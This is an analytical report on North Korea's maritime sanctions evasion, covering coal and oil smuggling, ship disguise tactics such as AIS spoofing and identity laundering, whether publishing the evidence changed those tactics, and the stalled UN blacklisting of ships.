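After the Panel closed, the Open Source Centre continued this work with commercial data. Its founder, James Byrne, told the Security Council in May 2025 that since October 2024 his team had tracked ships carrying coal and iron ore out of North Korea, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. *US to Seek UN Sanctions on Ships Taking North Korean Coal*, from Marine Link (2025), describes the ships as foreign-flagged. They loaded in North Korean ports, without a transfer at sea.

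Lloyd's List's *US accuses China of 'looking the other way' on North Korean imports* covers the same briefing. The centre had traced at least 18 voyages by six ships, and all but one voyage ended at a Chinese port. This evidence was more complete than most of what the Panel had published on the barges, because it showed where named ships' voyages began and ended. According to Lloyd's List, the governments that took over the monitoring cited it in their report later that month.

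Byrne returned to the Council on 30 April 2026 to discuss five more ships, which he said had made eight journeys into North Korea since November. The meeting transcript, the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026), includes his account of seven of those journeys.

| Ship | North Korean port | Date | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Songnim | April 2026 | Coal going into an open hold, and piles on the quay shrinking |
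| Peaceful 8 | Wonsan | March 2026 | Coal going into an open hold |
| Ostrov Antsiferova | Chongjin | Three visits, February to April 2026 | Open holds, with piles beside the ship on the first two visits |
| Fu Run Da 1 | Nampo | February 2026 | The ship at the coal terminal, then leaving with coal in its hold |
| Dream Wave | Tanchon | November 2025 | The ship anchored outside the port, then sailing towards coal on the pier |

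The Orion is the strongest case. The Russian-flagged ship broadcast its position openly from Songnim, and three satellite companies photographed it there with different types of sensor. The shrinking coal piles show that the ship was loading coal, not unloading it. The Peaceful 8 broadcast a false voyage to the Russian Far East. Planet Labs images show empty sea at the positions it broadcast, and others from the same day show the ship at Wonsan.

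The evidence for the Dream Wave is weaker because the images Byrne described show it approaching the coal but not loading any. The Ostrov Antsiferova had open holds and working cranes beside it, which suggests loading, but Byrne did not describe coal going into the ship.

The American representative called the evidence irrefutable and said ships were taking the coal and ore to foreign ports, most notably in China. That is a fair summary of the 2025 findings, but in 2026 Byrne described where the ships had loaded without tracing their cargoes to any foreign port.

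Russia's representative told the Council that Byrne's organisation was deeply embedded in the British military and political establishment. He did not dispute any ship, date or image, although two of the five vessels sailed under the Russian flag. China's representative did not mention the ships. China could no longer dismiss the images as coming from an unnamed government, because anyone could buy them. Ten governments and the European Union's diplomatic service later said that the evidence indicated clear violations. Their *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also urged the 1718 Committee to blacklist seven ships nominated earlier.

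### How much coal left in 2025?

South Korea's intelligence service estimated that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025. Opposition lawmaker Yu Yong-weon made the figure public, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026), which does not explain how the service calculated it. At $100 a ton, the coal would have been worth $150 million.

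Three weeks later, the Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR) and the British research group Data Desk published a count that suggests a much larger trade. They looked for large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports and found 783 in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. At Nampo the number rose from 554 to more than 3,000. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) notes that the count includes every cargo ship, whatever it was carrying.

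These figures are hard to reconcile. If the Member State was right about 2019, North Korea was exporting about 5.5 million tons of coal a year. The South Korean estimate for 2025 is little more than a quarter of that, yet the number of ships in the images had risen almost fivefold. The intelligence service may have missed most of the trade, or the Member State may have overestimated it in 2019. The ship count could also be misleading, because a ship that waits for a month can appear in many images, and analysts with more images will see more ships. Legal trade also recovered after the pandemic, which could have added ships to the count. The count is good evidence that the ports were busier, but it cannot be converted into tons of coal.

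NKHR called 1.5 million tons a "bare minimum", arguing that it would fill fewer than 40 bulk carriers holding about 39,000 tons each. That number depends on the size of the ships, and the five vessels in Byrne's 2026 briefing were between 97 and 130 metres long, whereas a 39,000-ton carrier is usually about 180 metres. With loads like the Unson 7's, 1.5 million tons would take about 326 voyages, or almost one a day. The official estimate may still be too low, but NKHR's calculation does not show that it is.

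### Coal passed off as Russian

The intelligence service also believed that North Korea had recently tried to sell more coal to China and other countries by labelling it as Russian. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report* describes an earlier Panel finding that exporters had used false papers listing Russia or China as the coal's origin.

Some sellers falsely claimed that a ship had visited Russia, which port records can disprove. The DN5505 brought coal to the South Korean port of Pohang in February 2019, supposedly from Nakhodka in Russia's Far East, but Russia confirmed to the UN Panel of Experts that it had no record of the ship entering its ports in the relevant periods. Other sellers sent the coal through Russia, so port records made the false origin more convincing. In October 2019, a South Korean court convicted four people and five companies over North Korean coal exported through the Russian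 port of Kholmsk in 2017.

Images are least useful at Rajin, a port in the city of Rason, because of the exemption for Russian coal. 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025) describes large amounts of coal around a pier there run by a Russian company that is allowed to ship Russian coal. Russian and North Korean coal look the same from above, so 38 North could not tell which it was. To find out, an investigator would need rail records, the notices that exporters must send to the 1718 Committee, or a sample of the coal.

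The same uncertainty affects the most recent reports. Sokolin (2026), in *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme*, found that at least 13 North Korean ships, several of them under sanctions, had broadcast positions near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East in about a month. Sokolin thought the likely purpose was to conceal exports of coal or other goods. The ships may have been there, or they may have sent false positions as the Peaceful 8 did. Satellite images of the terminal on those dates could show whether the ships were there, but only loading records or a sample could show whose coal they carried.

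## Did publishing the evidence change how the smugglers worked?

When a ship was named, its operators often responded by disguising it, but smugglers seldom gave up a method because it had been described. They adopted a new tactic almost every year between 2017 and 2023. However, they were already using some of these new tactics when the ones they supposedly replaced became public, and they kept using many older tactics for years after the Panel had described them.

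### Which tactic came first?

For each tactic, the table lists an early case with its date, and the date by which the tactic was publicly known. Smugglers may have used any of these tactics before the case listed.

| Tactic | Early case | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off AIS | Petrel 8, after the UN blacklisted it in October 2017 | December 2017 |
| Obtaining a new IMO number by fraud | Talent Ace, December 2017 | 2019 |
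| Broadcasting another ship's IMO number | Yuk Tung, May 2018 | March 2019 |
| Direct delivery | Sen Lin 01, January 2019 | Later in 2019 |
| Taking over an identity that another ship has given up | Subblic, March 2019 | March 2021 |
| Sheltering in Chinese territorial waters | Several tankers, by early 2020 | March 2020 |
| Meeting just outside the Nampo lock gate | North Korean and foreign tankers, 2020 | March 2021 |
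| Using a second ship as a decoy | SF Bloom, February 2022 | March 2023 |
| Broadcasting false positions | New Konk, April 2023 | September 2023 |

The smugglers also made smaller changes. In 2019 the UN Panel of Experts reported that supply ships were using class B AIS sets, which are meant for small craft and send weaker, less frequent signals. By 2022 foreign tankers were meeting North Korean ones in North Korea's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. In 2023 a UN Member State identified a new area for coal transfers near Taishan Island, south of Ningbo-Zhoushan.

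If publication caused this sequence of tactics, smugglers should have taken up each new tactic after an older one became public, and then used the older one less. The dates only partly fit that pattern. The Sen Lin 01 was sailing directly to Nampo two months before the Panel reported that the Yuk Tung had used another ship's identity. The Subblic began broadcasting as another ship in the same month as that report, but the identity it used had taken much longer than a month to prepare.

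### The New Konk, 2019 to 2023

The tanker New Konk used most of these tactics, so its history allows a closer check. On 19 June 2019 a Member State photographed it in the East China Sea beside the Vifine, which made at least five deliveries to Nampo between May and July. At the time the New Konk was a supply ship, but it soon began delivering to Nampo itself.

The ship last broadcast its own IMO number and MMSI in October 2019. The UN Panel of Experts published the photograph in March 2020, so that report cannot have prompted the change. However, the Panel had written to the owner before publishing, which could have warned the owner even if nobody replied. The crew may also have noticed whoever took the photograph in June.

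At some point in 2020 the New Konk sailed as the "M0uson", with a zero in place of the first "o". It broadcast an MMSI that had belonged to the tanker Mouson 328 under the flag of Palau. The Mouson 328 had moved to Panama's flag in May 2019 and no longer needed the number. The Panel identified the ship as the New Konk by comparing hull measurements in an image from August 2020.

The New Konk's disguise was better than the Yuk Tung's, which a search for duplicate signals would have exposed. The UN Panel of Experts noted that the New Konk could use the Mouson 328's details without causing obvious AIS anomalies because the real Mouson 328 had also taken a new identity.

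After that, the New Konk's operators disguised the ship with paint and invented names. According to The Conversation, it entered the Fujian Yihe shipyard in eastern China in late 2020 with a red deck and came out with a green one. It then broadcast the name F.Lonline, and by September 2021 it was also using the name Lifan.

The UN Panel of Experts repeatedly published details of how the New Konk operated, with little visible effect. In its March 2023 report, the Panel found that the New Konk and another tanker, the Unica, were still using known false names (UN Panel of Experts, 2023). They anchored around Sansha Bay, on the Chinese coast, between voyages. They collected fuel from known supply ships in the Taiwan Strait and transferred it to North Korean tankers in North Korea's economic zone.

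Four weeks after that report, the New Konk's crew tried a new tactic, broadcasting a false position. An AIS set normally takes its position from a satellite-navigation receiver. If a crew feeds it invented coordinates, the ship appears to be on an ordinary voyage while it lies at anchor. On 4 April 2023, tracking data showed the F.Lonline passing through the Taiwan Strait into the South China Sea. Satellite images showed that the ship was in Sansha Bay when the false track began, and The Conversation published images of it there dated 8 and 9 April.

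The New Konk was also broadcasting as the Lifan, and it sailed north under that name until it stopped broadcasting in mid-April. On 21 April a ship of similar length was in waters where tankers like it usually met North Korean ones. The Unica had begun broadcasting a false track at about the same time, and the UN Panel of Experts took this as an attempt to confuse ship tracking. The Panel had not seen false positions in the North Korean trade before, although ships in Latin American and Middle Eastern waters had already used them.

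A false AIS track can be harder to notice than a gap in the signal. But gaps often have innocent explanations, so a false track is stronger evidence once a satellite image contradicts it. Interference from someone else's equipment can shift a ship's reported position, but it would not make the ship broadcast under two false names.

The timing fits the idea that the March report prompted the change, but the choice of name counts against it. The Panel had already identified F.Lonline as false, so operators hiding from readers of its reports would have done better to pick a new name. The operators were more likely trying to fool people who checked only the ship's track, or they did not care what the Panel knew.

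In May the New Konk apparently began sailing as the Lian, using the MMSI of the Joffa, a tanker it had met at sea in December 2021. The Panel had already reported that the Joffa went to the scrapyard in April 2022. The Yuk Tung had also used a scrapped ship's MMSI, so smugglers were still using this trick four years after the Panel explained it. On the night of 3 July the New Konk transferred oil to the North Korean tanker Chang Hae 2, which took it to Nampo. The New Konk broke down later that year.

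### How a ship gets a second IMO number

A private company, IHS Markit, issued IMO numbers for the International Maritime Organization and relied largely on documents and photographs. A fraudster can disguise an old ship, describe it as new and apply for another number. In *Unmasked*, Boling, Kuo and colleagues (2021) at the American research group C4ADS call this "vessel identity laundering". C4ADS had found at least 11 ships involved in such schemes.

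The earliest reported case of identity fraud in the North Korean trade was the coal ship Xin Sheng Hai. On 14 December 2017 it stopped broadcasting its own identity, and six hours later began broadcasting as the Talent Ace, with a new IMO number. South Korea detained it a month later. In NK News' *Sophisticated N. Korean vessel identify fraud can happen "very easily"*, Griffiths, the Panel's coordinator, warned that other blacklisted ships had strong financial reasons to do the same.

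The Mouson 328 got its new identity in a similar way. In late 2019 somebody obtained an IMO number for the Cherry 19, supposedly a newly built tanker flying the flag of Dominica but really the Mouson 328. Maritime authorities withdrew the number when they found that the application was fraudulent, but in October 2020 the ship reportedly joined the Thai register as the Smooth Sea 29, using the Cherry 19's papers. The new identity hid the ship's record, which included voyages to North Korean waters in May and June 2019. It also made the Mouson 328's old identity available for the New Konk to use.

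Boling and colleagues traced an even more elaborate case, that of the tanker Subblic. The Smooth Sea 28, an old Thai tanker, moored in Bangkok in December 2016, and workers rebuilt its deck over the next 20 months. In September 2018 it sailed to Fujian Yihe, the yard that later repainted the New Konk. According to maritime records, the yard launched a new tanker called the Smooth Sea 22 four days after the Smooth Sea 28 arrived. On 2 January 2019 the Smooth Sea 28's signal stopped in a nearby bay, and three minutes later the Smooth Sea 22 broadcast for the first time, about 300 metres away.

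The old tanker Smooth Sea 28 had apparently taken on the identity of a new tanker, leaving its original identity unused. In March 2019 the company that owned the Subblic bought the Smooth Sea 28 on paper, under the new name Hai Zhou 168. The company was probably buying only the identity, since no such ship was for sale any more. The Subblic began using that identity the same month, and satellite images from May confirmed that the ship using it was the Subblic. A second tanker in the North Korean trade, the Xing Ming Yang 888, used the same identity in May 2020.

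The Mouson 328 had also been at Fujian Yihe, in October 2019. The shared yard and the similar names (Smooth Sea 22, 28 and 29) suggest that the two schemes had organisers in common. But yards repair and repaint many ships for ordinary reasons, so a visit alone is weak evidence of a link.

### The SF Bloom and its decoy, 2022

Smugglers can also use a second ship to create a false alibi. In February 2022 the container ship SF Bloom loaded at Bayuquan, in north-eastern China, for a voyage to North Korea. The SF Bloom and the Tong Kang, a Chinese ship of similar length, stopped transmitting around 16 February. On 20 February the Tong Kang started broadcasting as the SF Bloom and sailed south.

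By 3 March the false SF Bloom was at anchor near Hai Phong, in Vietnam. A Member State's image from that day shows the real ship at Nampo, about 2,700 kilometres away. The tracking data alone showed a continuous voyage in the wrong direction.

The Tong Kang later went back to its own name but kept broadcasting the SF Bloom's IMO number, which made the link easier to find. The Panel thought the Tong Kang might also have made the voyage to take the SF Bloom's crew home, since they had joined their ship at Hai Phong.

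### Did exposure cause the changes?

Boling and colleagues make the best case that publishing the evidence changed how the smugglers worked. Japan's military photographed the Subblic beside a North Korean tanker in February 2018, and the pictures appeared in the press. According to Boling and colleagues, the ship never broadcast its own identity again, because anyone dealing with it would have attracted attention.

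Two dates weaken this argument. The UN Panel of Experts wrote in 2020 that the Subblic's last recorded signal was in October 2017, four months before the photographs. The Smooth Sea 28 had moored in Bangkok 14 months before the photographs. The photographs gave the Subblic's owner a good reason to buy a clean identity, but other people may already have been preparing that identity to sell to any buyer.

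Exposure may also have led owners to scrap some ships. NK News' *North Korea scraps massive 'motherships' after using them to smuggle oil* describes a trend, identified by the Panel, in which tankers were scrapped soon after attracting monitors' attention, which destroyed physical evidence. These included the Xiang Shun and the Hong Hu. Another, the Sky Venus, had belonged to its new owners only since August 2020, according to The Korea Times (2023). It is unlikely to be a coincidence that several tankers from one supply chain were scrapped so soon after investigators noticed them, even though old tankers get scrapped anyway.

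Publication may have had an indirect effect through banks, insurers and ports. Many of them learned to treat an AIS gap as a warning sign, which made switching off AIS riskier. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a study of false positions worldwide, gives this as the reason a blacklisted ship might falsify its track instead. It estimates that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships had probably done so, a range that shows how hard the practice is to measure. Windward's *What's new in the world of sanctions and the DPRK?* also says that tracking systems now flag AIS gaps quickly and are more likely to miss a false identity. Windward sells software for finding false identities, so it has an interest in saying this, but the New Konk's record supports it.

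Blacklisting alone can explain some of the same behaviour. The Security Council listed the tanker Kingsway in December 2017, which barred it from every port. Taiwan turned it away from Kaohsiung in January 2018. Within weeks it was anchored off Singapore, where its deck was changing from grey to green, and by July it was broadcasting a fraudulent identity. The owner of a blacklisted ship needs a new name for it whether or not investigators' methods have been published. But blacklisting cannot explain the New Konk's behaviour, because the UN had still not listed that ship in March 2023.

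Naval and air patrols are the best explanation for the smugglers' use of territorial waters. The UN Panel of Experts reported in 2021 that suspect ships were moving into Chinese waters, where foreign monitoring vessels could not follow. Two of the Panel's experts wanted more corroboration of this account and said the resolutions gave no state a right to follow and monitor ships. Captains who saw patrol aircraft overhead would have known they were being watched without reading a UN report. Patrols probably also explain why smugglers made their transfers shorter and often worked at dawn or dusk.

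Cost explains direct delivery better than secrecy does. When a large foreign tanker sails to Nampo, small North Korean tankers don't have to spend fuel and time collecting cargoes at sea. But the foreign tanker has to unload at one of the most closely watched docks in the country, so smugglers who were mainly trying to avoid cameras would not have chosen this method.

### The test of 2020

Events in 2020 allow a comparison between the effects of publication and the pandemic. In March, the UN Panel of Experts named ten foreign or formerly foreign tankers that had delivered directly to North Korea. The Panel found in its midterm report that year that many of the ships it had investigated in March were still making such deliveries. Its list of repeat offenders for January to September 2020 includes six of the ten, among them the Subblic, the Unica and the Diamond 8. Some of those deliveries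 came before the March report, but the practice clearly continued after it.

Foreign tankers kept delivering fuel directly to Nampo for months after the evidence was published. North Korea's border closure changed that within weeks. After a probable ban on foreign ships at the port in late July, the tankers began handing over their fuel outside the lock gate, with at least one apparent exception, a delivery by the Xin Hai on 1 September. The change lasted, and by 2023 the Panel was calling these ships "former direct delivery vessels".

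Chinese tolerance helps explain why the ships kept returning to the same anchorages. 38 North's *Takeaways From the UN Panel of Experts Report* (2020) argued that China had become comfortable violating the sanctions and no longer cared about getting caught. The Panel had been reporting since 2020 that tankers sheltered in Sansha Bay, and a Member State photographed several of them there again on 6 January 2023. When the Panel asked about four such tankers, China replied that it had no record of them entering or leaving its ports since 2020. The tankers could still have anchored in the bay without entering a port.

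If China tolerated the ships, their operators may not have needed to hide them from its coastguard. But they still had to deceive fuel suppliers, insurers and anyone else watching from a distance, which could explain the New Konk's false track.

Russian fuel became a major alternative only in March 2024, so it can't explain the earlier changes. Open loading at Vostochny did not end the experiments either. In April 2024, a tracking signal under the name Nam Dae Bong appeared beside another tanker near Kuala Lumpur, and experts told NK News (2024) that someone might have been testing a new way to fake ships' identities.

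Exposure does not seem to have forced the smugglers to adapt, judging by the UN Panel of Experts' 2022 assessment. The Panel had found some new methods and new ships, but wrote that in general the same networks continued "using the same methodologies and in the same places".

### What did the tactics cost the smugglers?

Exposure can still be useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. Switching off AIS costs nothing, and painting on a new name costs very little. A false MMSI is also cheap. Boling and colleagues found sailors on online forums sharing the passcodes for reprogramming AIS sets, and a smuggler can also buy a second set.

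A fraudulent IMO number is much harder to obtain, because it takes forged papers, time and usually a shipyard. The Kingsway spent about nine months on the change after Taiwan turned it away. It then sailed for about 30 months before South Korea detained it in May 2021. In January 2021 it anchored at Kaohsiung, the port that had refused it three years earlier. The change was probably worthwhile for the Kingsway, which could not otherwise enter any port, but the Talent Ace was able to use its new identity for only a month.

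Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping* also describes the tactic as complex and time-consuming, and mentions earlier reports of work at yards in Indonesia, Thailand and China. This and Griffiths's view that the tactic was easy can both be true, since getting the number may be easy while preparing a convincing ship to match it is slow.

Longer supply chains also make smuggling slower and more expensive. The diesel that the Midas passed to the Shundlli in March 2023 apparently changed ships three times in all. Each transfer took time, involved another crew and a ship that somebody had to pay for, and gave investigators another owner to question. Using a vessel like the Tong Kang as a decoy ties it up for weeks.

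### Would secrecy have protected the methods?

Whether publication helps evaders depends on how easily they can change what investigators look for. Shortening a hull is much harder than repainting a deck, which they can do in days. They probably already knew that investigators could measure hulls. In late 2018, more than two years before the Panel published its comparison of the New Konk and the Mouson 328, the tankers Kingsway and Twins Bull swapped their fraudulent identities. The Kingsway is 107.2 metres long. On paper, its first false identity belonged to a ship about five metres shorter, and its second to a ship of 108 metres. Boling and colleagues think the operators were correcting a mismatch.

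Clues from smugglers' mistakes are easier to lose. During that swap, both tankers broadcast the same IMO number for two days. A careful operator who read about this, or about the number that the Tong Kang's operators forgot to change, could avoid the same mistake. The New Konk's 2020 disguise avoided the duplicate signals that had helped expose the Yuk Tung, so its operators may have learned from the Panel's account. But in early 2019, before that account appeared, the Subblic's suppliers had already left a gap between one user and the next.

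The Panel and C4ADS both favoured publishing. The Panel said it described the New Konk's exchange to help companies carry out checks and comply with the sanctions. Boling and colleagues wanted the Panel to go further and print a table of false identities in every report, and by 2022 it was publishing such a list for direct delivery tankers. They also asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to publish cancelled IMO numbers and photographs of registered ships. *Vessel identity laundering*, in Global Trade Review, reported the IMO's statement that its legal committee was working on fraudulent registration.

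Ordinary companies needed this information. In 2019 the blacklisted tanker New Regent tried to buy fuel from a South Korean-flagged ship while posing as the Hang Yu 11. No transfer took place, but the South Korean-flagged ship's owner told the Panel that it had checked the buyer's papers and regarded it as a normal vessel. The Panel pointed out that the buyer's AIS details were incomplete and partly invalid, its documents were out of date, and a photograph would have shown that it was a different ship. Another ship, the Infinite Luck, did fuel a North Korean tanker disguised as the Chinese Mingbo No. 5, although the Infinite Luck's owner said it normally asked for a photograph of the receiving ship.

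The Panel did withhold some information. It called one cooperative supplier "Supplier Ship X", blacked out details that could identify individuals, and was sometimes vague about its methods. In the main text of its September 2023 report, it said only that it had used "various vessel behavioural analyses and various signatures" to identify ten Chinese ships that had joined the North Korean fleet. This vagueness was sensible, because a crew can change a ship's behaviour more easily than its hull, but it also makes the finding harder for outsiders to check. China often complained that the Panel had given it too little information to investigate.

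## What happened to ships that were exposed?

Most of the exposed ships kept sailing. Some governments detained ships or removed them from their registers, but the 1718 Committee stopped blacklisting ships in 2018, before the Panel had published most of its cases against individual tankers and coal ships.

### The UN list stops growing

On 30 March 2018 the Committee blacklisted 27 ships, including the Yuk Tung. In October it added the Shang Yuan Bao, the New Regent and the North Korean tanker Kum Un San 3. Those 30 ships equal about half of the 59 on the UN list, as counted by OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists. Depending on the resolution, a listing can require states to freeze the ship as an asset, remove its flag and keep it out of their ports except in an emergency or for an approved humanitarian purpose.

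The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*, which summarises a February 2025 Voice of America analysis, reports that the UN had added no ships to its sanctions list since 2018, largely because China and Russia were opposed. The Panel recommended 14 ships in its March 2020 report, according to The Star's *UN experts want to blacklist 14 ships over N. Korea sanctions*, but the Committee listed none of them. In 2023 the Panel recommended 20, and China and Russia blocked those as well.

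There was good reason to hesitate over at least one of the 14 ships, the Bonvoy 3, because the Panel may have confused it with another ship of the same name. But that was a reason to examine each case separately, since the evidence against some of the others, such as the Yun Hong 8, was much stronger.

### What a listing did to a ship

A UN listing made it harder for a ship to trade openly, but several listed tankers stayed in the North Korean trade.

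| Ship | Listed | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsway | December 2017 | Sailed under false identities until South Korea detained it in May 2021 |
| Yuk Tung | March 2018 | Began broadcasting another ship's IMO number within eight weeks |
| Wan Heng 11 | March 2018 | Switched to direct deliveries; sailing as the Kum Jin Gang 3 by early 2020 |
| New Regent | October 2018 | Posed as the Hang Yu 11 in 2019; also switched to direct deliveries |

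The Wan Heng 11 and the New Regent had both supplied North Korean tankers at sea before the UN Panel of Experts found them delivering directly to North Korea. Being on the UN list may have encouraged this, since a tanker barred from every other country's ports has little to lose by sailing to the North Korean port of Nampo. But the Tianyou also switched to direct deliveries without being listed, so listing cannot be the whole explanation.

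North Korea also bought ships that were not on the list, although the Council had banned such purchases in 2016. Voice of America found 160 North Korean ships in tracking data for 2024. Fewer than ten were under UN sanctions, so a port official who checked only the UN list would have missed the rest. North Korea had acquired 81 of the 160 since the ban, including 15 in 2022 and 26 in 2023. Most of the newly acquired ships were built in the 2000s, while much of the old fleet dated from the 1970s.

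In early 2023, nine listed tankers were still delivering fuel. The tracking data probably understates how many listed ships were still working, because it includes only ships that broadcast. NK Pro's *Sanctioned North Korean oil tanker reappears after more than yearlong absence* reports that the sanctioned tanker Chon Ma San sent no signal for over a year, then began broadcasting again outside Nampo.

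### Losing a flag or a port

Some flag states acted without the Committee. Panama said in December 2018 that it had removed nine vessels from its register over sanctions concerns, according to NK Pro's *Shipping*. Palau removed the Rui Jin from its register in 2020. A ship without a flag should have trouble getting insurance or entering port, but its owner can apply to another register or claim a flag without registering. gCaptain's *Sanctions Seizures and the Limits of Maritime Visibility* reports that Malawi, which has no legitimate ship registry, discovered 24 sanctioned ships from several trades using its flag.

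RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* proposes that the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering, should also assess how countries supervise their ship registers. That would give governments with careless registers a financial reason to check their ships. It would not help when a ship flies a false flag, because the country it claims to be registered in may not know the ship exists.

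Port bans are also piecemeal. In August 2018 South Korea barred four ships that had brought in North Korean coal, and its courts later convicted people and companies involved in that trade. But the government also let in the Sheng Da 8, a cargo ship still on the American sanctions list, saying that it followed UN designations and not American ones (NK News' *Ship sanctioned by U.S. continues to use South Korean ports*). Under that policy, a veto at the UN could keep South Korean ports open to a ship the United States had sanctioned.

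Operators can stay in business after losing a ship. NK Pro's *Vessels in South Korea linked to older North Korean smuggling networks* examined two suspected ships that had been in South Korea for months, and linked them to companies and people that NK News had connected to North Korea in 2014.

### Ships that governments seized

The best-known seizure began in April 2018, when Indonesia stopped the North Korean bulk carrier Wise Honest with coal on board. The United States seized the ship in May 2019. It based its legal case on the operators' dollar payments for maintenance through American banks, so it did not need a new UN decision. American authorities later seized the tanker Courageous, which Cambodia had been holding. IHS Markit noted that both ships had stopped transmitting AIS signals and transferred cargo at sea, and that false cargo papers had helped payments pass through the American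 financial system. American prosecutors charged the Courageous's Singaporean owner, but he had not been arrested when a court ordered the tanker's forfeiture.

These cases required a port state willing to hold the ship and a government with legal grounds to seize it, which is a rare combination. South Korea detained the cargo ship Prada in March 2026, the country's first such action in two years, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea*.

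Operators may be able to afford losing even a seized ship. The Prada has a deadweight tonnage of 17,400, so a full load of coal would sell for up to about $1.7 million at $100 a ton. The Fu Xing 12, the coal ship that its buyer was supposed to scrap, cost about $2.5 million in 2019. Ships differ in size and condition, and operators would have to pay for the coal and the crew, but an old ship could probably earn back its price in a few voyages.

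Cambodia has seized three vessels carrying North Korean cargo, according to an American government memorandum reported in The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026). The memorandum does not name the ships, describe their cargo or date the seizures. They could have happened years before the memorandum was published in December 2026. The Courageous is unlikely to be one of the three, since it carried oil to North Korea. The American government also had a reason to mention the seizures, because it was explaining why Cambodia should be exempt from aid restrictions.

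### Did the ships become more active after the Panel closed?

Sanctioned ships linked to North Korea appear to have become more active. Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* reports that they made 25 foreign port calls in 2025, up from four in 2019. It also reports 91 suspected ship-to-ship transfers in 2025, the most in 11 years.

Both figures come from the study by NKHR and Data Desk that also counted ships in images of North Korean ports. All Eyes on Wagner's *Sailing Sanctions* (2026), which summarises the study and shares its title, mentions 47 "high-risk" vessels. Some were already under sanctions, and the researchers included the others because they operated in similar ways. In the study, a foreign port call means a sanctioned vessel's visit to a port outside North Korea, as recorded in ship-tracking data. The 91 transfers of cargo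 are suspected, not confirmed. Analysts usually infer a transfer when two ships stay close together at low speed for several hours, so the total depends on the distance and time they choose.

Better detection probably does not explain the rise in port calls from four to 25. Busy ports already had AIS receivers on shore in 2019, so a ship that was broadcasting when it docked would have been easy to record. The sanctioned fleet hardly grew, so having more ships to follow does not explain the rise either. The increase is also too large to be chance, unless one or two ships made most of the visits.

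However, crews may have left AIS on more often because they no longer feared the consequences, which would raise the count even if the number of visits stayed the same. A count based on AIS would also miss many visits, including all 43 trips to the Russian port of Vostochny that the Open Source Centre counted in 2024. BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* reports that every tanker on those trips arrived with its tracker off.

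Better detection could explain more of the rise in suspected transfers. According to gCaptain, optical satellites recorded over 84,000 ship-to-ship transfers worldwide in 2025, and AIS data showed over 319,000. Most had nothing to do with North Korea. When researchers pick out 91 suspicious events from that much traffic, a small change in satellite coverage or in what they count as suspicious could change the total considerably.

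A fairer comparison would use the same sensor and method throughout. Tearline's *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data* does this for large ships on the Taedong River near Nampo, using Sentinel-1 radar images from 2015 to 2025, so sharper cameras cannot explain the increases it describes. The number of images varied because one of the two satellites failed in 2021, so the useful measure is ships per image. This measure supports the idea that Nampo became busier, but it includes ships engaged in legal trade.

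North Korea's oil imports have not clearly grown since 2019. Yonhap reported that South Korea's intelligence service put the 2025 total at over 3.5 million barrels, more than seven times the UN cap. That is within the range the United States estimated for the first ten months of 2019.

The increase in activity is probably real, but it is harder to say how much the Panel's closure by Russian veto contributed. North Korea had reopened after the pandemic and was trading more with Russia, and some of the change came earlier. In August 2023, eight months before the Panel closed, Andrew Boling of C4ADS said that undisguised trade between China and North Korea had been growing and that North Korean ships routinely docked at Chinese ports (Radio Free Asia's *Ships sanctioned for trade with North Korea remain active*).

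Eleven governments took over the reporting in October 2024 as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, and published their first findings in *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). They cannot add ships to the UN list.

### The seven ships nominated in December 2025

In December 2025 the 1718 Committee received nominations for seven ships accused of carrying North Korean coal or iron ore: the Flyfree, Casio, Mars, Cartier, Sophia (also called the Prada), Armani and Yi Li 1. The Committee was still considering them on 29 May 2026, according to the joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

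By then South Korea already had one of the seven, the Prada. It had been at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, since March, although the foreign ministry did not confirm this until July. Officials said a joint investigation had confirmed sanctions violations and that they had seized the ship under the UN resolutions (The Korea Times' *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026)). The Korea Times reports that South Korea captured the ship and moved it to the port, but The Maritime Executive reports that it docked there on 21 March for unknown reasons, in which case South Korea was partly lucky.

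The seizure shows that a government can enforce the existing bans without a new listing. Listing the other six ships would still matter, because every port state would then have to refuse them entry, even if it had not investigated their cargoes.

### Was the problem finding the ships or acting on the evidence?

Detection was the problem with ships that nobody could name, such as most of the Chinese coal barges. Disguises also protected ships that the Committee had already listed, including the Yuk Tung and the Kingsway.

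Governments also had to be willing to keep watching ships. In June 2024, two Chinese fighter jets circled a Dutch frigate that was monitoring the sanctions in the East China Sea, and other Chinese aircraft approached its helicopter (Chang, 2025). Patrols continued, and The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* describes a three-month naval deployment in 2026.

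Once investigators had identified a ship, the main obstacle was usually getting a decision to act. The Panel made 34 recommendations in its 2020 and 2023 reports, and none led to a listing. A few may have been mistaken, but it is unlikely that all were. Russia could also protect ships under its own flag. Lloyd's List reports that four Russian cargo ships made at least 64 voyages between Rajin and Russian ports after September 2023, in a trade that included munitions. Other governments knew the route but could not board the ships on the high seas without Russia's consent.

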